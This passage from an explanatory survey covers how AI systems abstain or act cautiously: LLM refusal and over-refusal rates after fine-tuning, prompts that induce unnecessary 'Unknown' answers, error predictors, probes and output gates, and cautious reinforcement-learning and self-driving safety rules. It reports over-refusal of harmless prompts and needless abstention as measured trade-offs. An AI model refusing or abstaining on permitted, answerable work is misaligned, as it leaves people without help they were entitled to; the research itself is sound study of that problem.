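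Training results also suggest that abstaining on unanswerable questions and refusing dangerous requests share part of a mechanism. When Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to abstain on questions it could not answer, its refusal rate on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 26.4% to 59.6%. Qwen's rose from 35.3% to 54.8%, but Gemma's fell from 82.8% to 68.6%.

These studies suggest that abstention has several triggers that partly share a mechanism for declining. In another 2026 study, cited by Itai and colleagues, Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. It is unclear how much of the mechanism is shared. Son and colleagues kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes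 cases in which a model should have abstained and did not.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The problems came from FLD, a set of artificial problems, and FOLIO, a set written by people. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer.

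| Model | Test | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

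Offering a random word instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model chose "Cerulean", and its output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". On ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions, however, adding an "Unknown" option reduced accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were right. Some of the abstentions were therefore unnecessary, but guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models guessed on every problem they couldn't solve, they could solve about 32% of them.

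The "Unknown" option made the models too cautious, but their abstentions were partly useful. Averaged over the six rows, the models answered 65% of the problems when "Unknown" was available and got about 9% of those answers wrong, compared with 21% when they had to answer every problem. They also chose "Unknown" much more often on problems that could not be settled, so their abstentions were not random.

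Ling and colleagues estimated the probability of "Unknown" at each layer of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to see where the effect arises. Adding the option raised this probability mainly in the later layers, especially in the version fine-tuned on example replies. This measurement doesn't track the correct answer, so it doesn't directly support their conclusion that the later layers override a correct answer that the middle layers still hold. They also used a classifier to label the models' written reasoning on problems where the models abstained. The reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to a wrong one in 37.4%, which is weak evidence that the models had usually solved the problem.

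In the Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" less often, and by 31 billion parameters they differed little from the base models. The effect may therefore be weaker in the largest systems. These problems also include every fact needed to solve them, so they do not show how an "Unknown" option would affect answers to questions about rarely mentioned facts.

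## Separate error predictors and output checks for question answering

Instead of relying on a language model to abstain on its own, a developer can add a component that checks each answer before the user sees it. This component can be an error predictor trained on graded answers. Other checks repeat the question several times, change the documents the model reads, or count expressions of doubt in its written reasoning. All of these are explicit rejectors with adjustable cut-offs.

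### Retraining the model or training an error predictor

A developer with 2,000 labelled questions from an unfamiliar source could add them to the answering model's training data or use them to train an error predictor to recognise when that model fails. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared the two uses with BERT.

The answering model was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. Five other datasets supplied foreign questions about news articles, web snippets and other text. Each experiment gave the developer one of these five datasets and reserved another for the test, which makes 20 pairings. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from the reserved dataset, which neither component had seen.

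The error predictor was a random forest, which averages the outputs of multiple decision trees. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer and BERT's five highest softmax probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from outside it, each labelled by whether BERT had answered correctly. These labels let it accept the outside questions that BERT gets right, whereas outlier exposure would have trained it to reject outside questions in general.

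| Answering model | Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SQuAD | softmax response | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Trained on SQuAD and foreign data | softmax response | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Trained on SQuAD | error predictor, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained on SQuAD | error predictor, SQuAD and foreign data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Trained on SQuAD | perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

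BERT answers about 60 of every 100 test questions correctly. A perfect selector could accept all 60 right answers plus 15 wrong ones and still be 80% accurate. At the same accuracy, the best error predictor in the table accepts about 45 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so it withholds 15 correct answers. Both selectors use the same answering model, so the 19-point gap in the share of questions answered comes entirely from the error predictor ranking some wrong answers above right ones. At 90% accuracy, the error predictor withholds more than half of the correct answers.

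Some of the gap is due to strict grading. For one pairing, Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident answers that had been graded as errors and found that 62 were acceptable, such as a phrase slightly longer than the official answer.

Softmax response does poorly here because the same score corresponds to different accuracy on different datasets. Among answers with a softmax response of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only 45% on questions from other datasets, so no single threshold suits both. The error predictor can partly correct for this by using passage length, which differs between datasets. Without passage length as a feature, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

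Passage length is a weak clue that an input is rare, since an unusual question can come with a passage of ordinary length. The error predictor gained most when the two foreign datasets were similar, such as when both used web snippets. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The error predictor had almost no advantage over softmax response when all the test questions came from one source.

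The result also reversed when the developer had examples from the actual test source. Retraining BERT on them gave an average selective risk of 16.4% over all coverage levels, compared with 17.9% for the error predictor. Retraining the answering model is therefore the better choice when the developer knows which unfamiliar questions to expect. The error predictor is more useful for unforeseen questions, where it added about four points of coverage over retraining.

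### Error predictors for language models

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, applied the idea to six open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They graded the models' answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and trained three kinds of error predictor:

- A probe is a small network that reads the language model's last layer of activations and leaves the model unchanged.
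- A LoRA predictor also adjusts a copy of the language model by adding small trainable matrices.
- A LoRA predictor with a prompt asks the adjusted copy whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

The last kind worked best, especially on open-ended questions. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The predictor did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although its training data included almost no social science. Unlike the probe, it also worked on open-ended questions after training on multiple-choice ones.

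A harder test used 62 programming problems, a kind of task that was not in the training data. The table compares the predictor with asking the original model whether its answer is true. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Problems solved | AUC, asking → predictor | Calibration error, asking → predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 0.66 → 0.85 | 70% → 21% |
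| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 53% → 56% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 0.57 → 0.80 | 41% → 46% |

The predictor ranked answers better for all three models, though the LLaMA figure depends on just two correct answers. For two of the models, its probabilities were still wrong by about 50 percentage points. A developer could use the ranking on programming problems but would need graded programming answers to set a new threshold.

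To test what the predictor learns, Kapoor and colleagues also replaced every answer in its training data with an incorrect one but kept the original grades, so it could learn only which questions the language model tends to get wrong. It still did about as well as the probe, though much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Part of the original predictor's skill therefore comes from learning which topics are hard, and it can learn little about the difficulty of topics that rarely appear among the graded answers.

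An error predictor can be built from a different model than the one it checks. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. A developer can therefore train an open model to check a closed one.

### Whether probes transfer to new datasets

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a simpler probe that gives its score before the model writes anything. They recorded activations h at the end of each question, then averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The probe is the difference between these averages:

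w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means the activations resemble those for questions the model gets right. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and computed the probe from TriviaQA's quiz questions. As few as 160 graded questions gave a usable probe.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) also tested transfer, training probes on RAGTruth and testing them on HaluEval. Both datasets contain answers with invented details. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested transfer using classifiers trained on individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

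| Study | Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | quiz questions | other quiz questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Same | quiz questions | people's birth years | 0.68–0.83 |
| Same | quiz questions | which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Same | quiz questions | grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
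| Same | RAGTruth | HaluEval, dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Same | RAGTruth | HaluEval, summaries | 0.64–0.70 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | one of six domains | same domain | 0.78 on average |
| Same | one of six domains | another domain | 0.56 on average |

Probes transferred from one set of factual questions to another, but hardly at all from factual questions to word problems. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), however, a probe trained on grade-school math problems worked well on olympiad problems, and vice versa, even with the threshold from the original dataset.

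However, probes can transfer poorly even between datasets that share a task. RAGTruth includes summaries, yet the probes trained on it lost 0.10 to 0.17 in AUC on HaluEval's summaries. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither a linear probe nor its own extended version transferred robustly between three question-answering datasets. It suggests that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error.

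Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different "hallucination neurons". Their six domains also differ in task, ranging from trivia to judging the sentiment of financial news and finding flaws in code, so the drop may be due more to the task than to the knowledge. Training each classifier also involved selecting from more than 300,000 neuron measurements using at most 1,000 questions, which makes overfitting likely. With different random seeds, the selected sets of neurons overlapped by only about 47%.

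Of these tests, the birth-year questions are the most similar to the question about the botanist. An AUC of 0.68 to 0.83 is well above chance, but some errors still get high scores. One of Mistral 7B's most confident wrong answers was that the writer A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882.

### An instruction, a gate and both together

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that blocks doubtful answers. The gate computes a score S from three signals and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55:

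S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- P measures how much the answer changes when the question is reworded, with 1 meaning no change.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Ten could be answered from the supplied text. The others lacked the necessary text, came with two contradictory sources, came with related text that did not contain the answer, or were worded to pressure the model to answer confidently without evidence. The table shows the percentage of all questions that received a wrong or unsupported answer.

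| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

The gate and the instruction made different errors. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through seven of the ten answers to questions with contradictory sources. The model picked one source and kept to it, so its answers were consistent and their words appeared in the text. Even with the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26), S is 0.54, just below the cut-off. With the instruction, both models declined to answer in all of these cases, but they also declined one of the ten answerable questions. The combined system did the same, because it abstains whenever either the gate or the instruction leads to abstention.

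Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no hallucinations with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference between 6% and 4% is a single question.

The gate made a bigger difference in a second test of 100 questions with no supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62, while the gate blocked all 100. But the test counted even true answers as errors, so a rule that blocked every question without supporting text would also have scored 100%. The gate may be a useful backup for models that follow instructions poorly. However, all three models are old, and the combined system needs about 22 model calls per question.

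### Changing the names in the evidence

Consistency checks cannot tell whether an answer comes from the supplied documents or from the model's memory. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, test this by changing the names:

1. Software finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and documents.
2. It replaces each one throughout with an invented name of the same type.
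3. The model answers the altered question, and the software changes any invented names in the answer back to the originals.
4. The system does this with three sets of invented names and abstains unless at least two of the three answers match the original one.

In one example, a model was asked what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, given a document that states only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, so a consistency check would accept the answer. When Bale's name was replaced with "Elian Voss", the model still answered "winger", but with two other invented names it replied that the document did not give the position. Only one of these three answers matched the original, so the system abstained.

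The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained on FaithEval, where no question is answerable from its documents, and on MIRAGE, where the questions are answerable. The "Sufficient Context" method scores whether the documents contain enough information.

| Method | Abstains on FaithEval (should be high) | Abstains on MIRAGE (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 16.4% | 1.8% |
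| Sufficient Context | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds caught about as many unanswerable questions as Sufficient Context, and it almost never abstained on answerable ones. It did little to catch ordinary mistakes. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1 with Twin Worlds got 93.9% of questions right and abstained on 0.3%, so roughly 6% of its answers were wrong and passed the check. Such mistakes can pass because a model can misread a document in the same way whatever names it contains.

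The invented names should make the test less dependent on how famous a person is. When Nguyen and colleagues used well-known names from Wikipedia instead, their reliability score fell by 0.10 to 0.12. The test could help with obscure people if the system has documents about them, but if a user asks for the botanist's birthplace and the system has no documents, there is no evidence to alter.

### Stopping when the reasoning expresses doubt

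Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes write that a problem lacks information and then answer it anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these remarks as a signal to stop. Xie, Wang and colleagues compared models' reasoning on 400 grade-school problems and on versions that lacked a necessary fact, and compiled 102 phrases from the differences, such as "impossible to determine".

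Their software counts these phrases every 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). One stopping rule uses the number of phrases divided by the number of tokens so far. To set a conformal threshold, it records the highest value this density reaches on each of a set of solvable calibration problems. With 99 calibration problems and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the 99 values. This step doesn't require any unsolvable problems.

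Another rule compares the number of phrases, N, with the number expected after t tokens:

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Here μ is the average gap between phrases on solvable problems, and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If both are 500 tokens, a model would be expected to write about four such phrases in 2,000 tokens on a solvable problem, with a standard deviation of two. Ten phrases would give Z = 3. With eight checks and a 5% limit on false stops, the cut-off is about 2.5. Z exceeds this, so the system would stop the reasoning and could reply "I don't know".

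Xie and colleagues tested 12 models on four sets of mathematics problems. The density rule stopped 49% to 75% of the unsolvable problems, depending on the set, and 3% to 6% of the solvable ones. Without it, the models abstained on at most 9% of the unsolvable problems.

They also compared the density rule with a linear probe on two models with 14 billion parameters. On the two test sets closest to the calibration data, the probe wrongly stopped 3% to 6% of solvable problems. On the other two, it wrongly stopped 31% to 41%, while the density rule stayed between 3% and 6%. However, the probe caught more of the unsolvable problems on those two sets (88% to 98%, against 76% to 86% for the density rule).

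The phrases probably transfer better because "impossible to determine" means much the same in any problem. But the method works only if the model's uncertainty appears in the text it generates. A model that is confident in a wrong birthplace may generate none of the phrases, and a short answer can end before the first check at 250 tokens.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of a model's wrong answers, and the system abstains if either one flags the answer. If their misses are independent, the system misses 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the system misses 20%, the same as with one check. If the second check misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, the system misses 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%.

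The second check also blocks some correct answers. If each check blocks 5% of them independently, the two together block 9.75%. The developer can therefore lose almost twice as many correct answers for little or no reduction in errors.

Rare inputs make it more likely that the misses coincide. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, 100 of them on rare inputs, and both checks are much worse on those:

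| Inputs | Wrong answers | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 110 (12%) | 13 |
| Rare | 100 | 90 (90%) | 81 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 94 (9.4%) |

Each check still misses 20% of errors overall, and the misses are independent within each row. But 9.4% of errors pass both checks, more than twice the 4% a developer would calculate from the overall rates. Of the 94 errors that pass both, 81 are on rare inputs. An error that passes the first check is more likely to be on a rare input, where the second check also tends to miss errors.

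The checks can also fail for the same reason. If a familiar name leads a model to invent an answer, the model may give the same answer every time, so comparing samples would not reveal the error. A probe may not help either, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which models replied "I don't know" had some of the lowest probe scores, which suggests that their probe and learned abstention respond to much the same signal. Two error predictors trained on the same graded answers will also lack examples of the same rare topics.

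Checks that use different information may have fewer misses in common. Nguyen and colleagues selected 200 unanswerable questions on which sampled answers agreed and Sufficient Context gave a high score. Those two methods did badly because of this selection, abstaining on only 9% and 11% of the questions. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% and missed 29%, close to the 30% it missed on FaithEval with GPT-5.1. If it mostly missed the same questions as the other two methods, it should have done much worse on the selected questions. The comparison is rough because FaithEval contains different questions.

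All 200 questions came with documents. When a question about a rarely mentioned fact comes without them, sampled answers, probes and learned abstention all depend on what the same model learned in training. To find out how often two checks miss the same errors on such facts, a developer has to grade answers about them and count the errors that pass both checks.

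## Caution in agents that act

When an image classifier abstains, the photograph doesn't change and a doctor can look at it later. A self-driving car travelling at 72 km/h moves another 20 metres in the next second even if its software issues no command, so it has no neutral way to abstain. Braking to a halt may be the safest response in an empty car park but one of the most dangerous on a railway crossing. Chow's rule, in its basic form, uses a fixed penalty for abstaining. For an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, that penalty depends on the situation and can be higher than the penalty for a mistake.

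An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next, and some mistakes are permanent. An image classifier can mislabel images during training without hurting anyone, but a self-driving car can't safely learn to avoid cliffs by trial and error.

### Limits written in advance

A developer can list the states an agent may enter and train it to stay within them. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, describe a penalty that does this. Training maximises:

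reward − c × ρ, where ρ = −log(s − (1 − δ))

Here s is the long-run share of time the agent spends in permitted states, δ is the share it may spend elsewhere, and c is the weight of the penalty. With δ = 5%, ρ is 3.2 when s is 99%, 4.6 when s is 96% and 6.9 when s is 95.1%, and it grows without limit as s falls towards 95%. The developer writes the list and chooses δ and c, but changing any of them means training again, because training builds their effect into the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions.

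A limit on the average time spent in forbidden states is weak protection against a single disaster, since an agent that spends 1% of its time in them easily satisfies this limit. For rare situations, the bigger problem is that the list of forbidden states may be incomplete. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Be Cautious* that developers generally cannot list every hazard in a realistic application.

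A developer can add a separate check that replaces any action that would break a rule, instead of training the limit into the policy. The check is an explicit rejector that must also supply a safe action when it blocks an unsafe one.

### The safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules apply however the car's planning software works, so they can override a learned policy. The simplest one sets the minimum gap between a car and the car in front:

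d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time (not the penalty above);
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve;
- b_max, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

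The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only at its guaranteed minimum. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance.

The paper leaves the values to regulators, so these are only illustrative. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

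| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², as on snow | 95.5 m |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving while the gap is unsafe. With several cars nearby, the check computes the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest.

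Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe, and the proper response prevents one once the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

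They prefer a proof to road tests because the failures that matter are so rare. Their target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, and at 30 miles per hour a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even a test that long would be inconclusive, because a car that averaged one fatal accident per billion hours would have a 37% chance of finishing it without one. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting the test again.

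The proof depends on the parameters, and more cautious values make normal driving harder. If b_max is infinite, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider a rule under which a car changes lanes only if no other driver has to adjust. They reject it because the car would block traffic, which is comparable to over-abstention.

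The formula needs only speeds and distances, not training examples of unusual scenes. Suppose a car meets a wrong-way driver on a motorway, with both travelling at 20 m/s. For cars travelling towards each other, RSS uses a separate formula that adds the two stopping distances, which gives 131 metres with the same illustrative values for both cars. If the wrong-way car is only 100 metres away, the check makes the first car brake, even if the learned policy's training data included no wrong-way drivers.

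But the check gets speeds and distances from the perception system, which may also never have processed one. If perception reports that the other car is moving in the usual direction, the check applies the 40-metre rule and does not intervene for another 1.5 seconds. By then the cars are one second from colliding. If perception reports no car at all, the check has nothing to calculate. Similarly, the figure for snow helps only if the system detects snow.

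Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. This works well if the subsystems miss different things, but both may miss a rare object, just as two checks on a language model's answers may both fail on a rare input.

### Learning to ask for help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to work out for itself when and how to be cautious. In their simplest task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of 11 actions. Ten correspond to the digits, and each earns 1 point if it matches the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which stands for asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number, so it isn't told that the eleventh is safe.

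After training on 60,000 digits, the agent receives 10,000 photographs of clothing. It gets no rewards for these and has to act on what it learned from digits. By Chow's rule, it should guess only if its chance of being right is above 25%. Since no digit is a correct answer for a photograph of clothing, it should abstain on all of them.

A greedy agent trains one neural network to predict the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It asks for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. The predicted reward for asking is always about 0.25, so the agent doesn't ask if even one of the other ten predictions is higher by accident.

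The cautious agent uses many networks:

1. Train 2,000 networks on the digits, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples.
2. Draw N of them at random and calculate how well the current policy would do on the new images according to each.
3. Keep the k networks that give the policy the lowest scores, and adjust the policy to do better according to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn networks, for 100 rounds in all.

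Under the k-of-N rule, an agent with k = 1 and N = 20 optimises for the worst of 20 predictions, while an agent with k = N optimises for the average. All the networks have learned that asking for help earns 0.25 whatever the image shows. Their predicted rewards for calling a boot a 3 or a 7 differ, and the worst prediction for such a guess is often low.

### One image or ten thousand

At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, the agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images when the researchers optimised a separate policy for each image, but on 29% when they optimised one policy for all the images together. For handwritten letters, the figures were 68% and 6%.

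The gap arises because the rule looks for the worst network, and the worst network for one image may be a good one for another. Here is an invented example with three networks and one candidate guess per image. The numbers are the predicted rewards for guessing:

| Network | Boot | Shirt | Coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
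| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

If the agent considers each image separately, the lowest prediction for guessing is always 0, so it asks for help and gets 0.25. If it considers all three together, the lowest average prediction from any network is 0.57, so it guesses every time. Each network's high predictions on some images offset its low ones on others.

Optimising for each image is the better choice when a single wrong action could be disastrous, but it requires running the procedure again for every new input. It also makes the agent a little more cautious on familiar digits, where 1-of-20 asked for help 2% of the time instead of almost never. The agent mostly failed to ask for help with letters that resemble digits, such as o, s and z. Like a novelty detector, it can therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of image that looks like a familiar one.

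Nobody told the agent which action was safe, so in that sense it learned its caution. But k and N, which control how cautious it is, are still set by hand, as is the reward of 0.25 for help. Changing k or N requires rerunning the 100 rounds but not retraining the networks. In the driving task described below, those rounds took about three minutes, while training the 2,000 networks took about 833 hours of processor time.

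The agent also needs enough ordinary experience to learn that help is reliable. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, the researchers trained the networks on only 600 digits, and lowering k no longer made the agent more cautious on unfamiliar images. With 6,000 digits the effect returned and was stronger than with 60,000. But the per-image 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 9.1% of familiar digits, compared with 2.5% after training on all 60,000.

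### When the safe action changes

In the first task, asking for help earned the same reward for every image, so an agent could have learned to be cautious without examining the image. The later tasks remove this shortcut.

One of them has no help action. Choosing digit a earns a + 1 points if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 points if it is wrong. A correct 9 earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 1.22, while a correct 0 earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every choice has an expected score of −0.1, but low digits risk smaller losses. On clothing images, the cautious agents chose lower digits on average than the others.

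The next task adds a help action to these rewards and a signal that shows whether help is available. Asking for help earns 0.05 points if it is available and loses 1.22 if it is not. On clothing, the cautious agents asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low digits instead, so the same setting led to different safe actions depending on whether the agents could get help.

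Caution reduced performance on familiar images more here than in the first task. With help available and a separate policy for each image, the cautious agent (1-of-20) labelled 84.1% of ordinary test digits correctly, asked for help on 10.4% and got the remaining 5% or so wrong. An agent that optimised for the average (10-of-10) labelled 99.3% correctly. Without help, the cautious agent labelled 88.5% correctly, while the 10-of-10 agent stayed at 99.3%. Some of the cautious agent's extra errors probably came from choosing a low digit to limit the possible loss.

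The last task is a simple driving game on a grid. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 points for each space in a ditch, and loses points equal to twice its speed for driving over an obstacle. It can see two spaces ahead but can move three at a time. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

Agents that optimised for the average almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always brought high reward. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. They had never seen an obstacle on the road either, but some of their networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road. The k-of-N rule gives weight to such pessimistic predictions. If none of the networks had generalised this way, the rule would have had no such predictions to use.

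Mohammedalamen and colleagues begin their paper with the example of a car driving on snow for the first time. The snow looks unfamiliar and reduces the tyres' grip. The paper's method handles uncertainty about rewards but assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world. It could therefore help with the snow's unfamiliar appearance, but not with the loss of grip.

### Practising where crashes do no harm

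An agent can learn about differences in grip, size or weight by practising in many environments where these vary. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this called CARL. It trains a group of networks to predict what will happen after each action, using simulations in which some property changes between attempts. The agent cannot observe that property directly, so its predictions cover a range of outcomes.

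In the new environment, CARL simulates many possible sequences of actions, chooses the one with the best score and carries out its first action. It then plans again from the new position. The researchers tested two cautious ways of scoring a sequence:

- CARL (Reward) ignores the best γ per cent of predicted outcomes and scores the rest. They set γ to 50 "heuristically", so it considers the worse half.
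- CARL (State) takes the average predicted reward and subtracts λ × g, where g is the total predicted probability of catastrophe along the way. This requires labels in training that show which states are catastrophic.

Suppose a tight turn has an expected reward of 80 and a g of 0.6, while a wide turn has an expected reward of 60 and a g of 0.05. With λ = 10, the scores are 74 and 59.5, so the agent takes the tight turn. With λ = 100, the scores are 20 and 55, so the agent takes the wide turn. As with k and N, a developer can change λ to make the agent more or less cautious without retraining the networks.

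In the driving test, a simulated car had to turn right without touching the edge of the road. The car was between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide in training and up to 0.20 in the tests. At the greatest width, only CARL (State) managed the turn. The other methods, including CARL (Reward), hit the edge on nearly every attempt. The researchers also compared CARL (State) with an ordinary planner on a car 0.15 units wide. The ordinary planner clipped the corner, while CARL (State) drove more slowly and swung wide. Both used the same predictions, so the difference came from the scoring rule.

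CARL (Reward) needs no labelled catastrophes, but its results were less consistent. It did well at balancing long poles on a moving cart. On a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, it reached a reward of 750, compared with about 1,400 for CARL (State) and nearly 1,200 for the ordinary planner. A robotic hand rotating balls larger or smaller than those in training dropped them more often with CARL (Reward) than with the ordinary planner. Considering only the worse half of outcomes can make an agent overly cautious without keeping it away from the particular states that cause catastrophes.

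CARL (State) did slightly worse than less cautious methods on the driving and pole tasks when conditions matched those in training. When the pole length was 1.5 or more, compared with a maximum of 0.8 in training, nearly every method failed on nearly every attempt, and the two CARL versions only delayed the failure.

All these tests changed a property that had also varied in training, or disabled a different joint of the same robot. An agent trained on cars of many widths has some basis for caution with a wider one. If grip never varied in training, the networks' predictions of how the car will behave on ice may agree and all be wrong.

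### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Practice in simulation helps only with dangers that the simulation includes. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, call the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two untried actions has unlimited benefits and the other does unlimited harm. An agent with no other information can only guess, so any guarantee of safety requires a further assumption. A common one is that the agent can ask a mentor for help.

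*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a cautious agent mathematically. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, and updates its belief in each as evidence arrives. At every step it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen number β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

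In this invented example, the agent chooses between two routes, and the last two columns give the expected reward for each:

| World-model | Belief | Usual route | New shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

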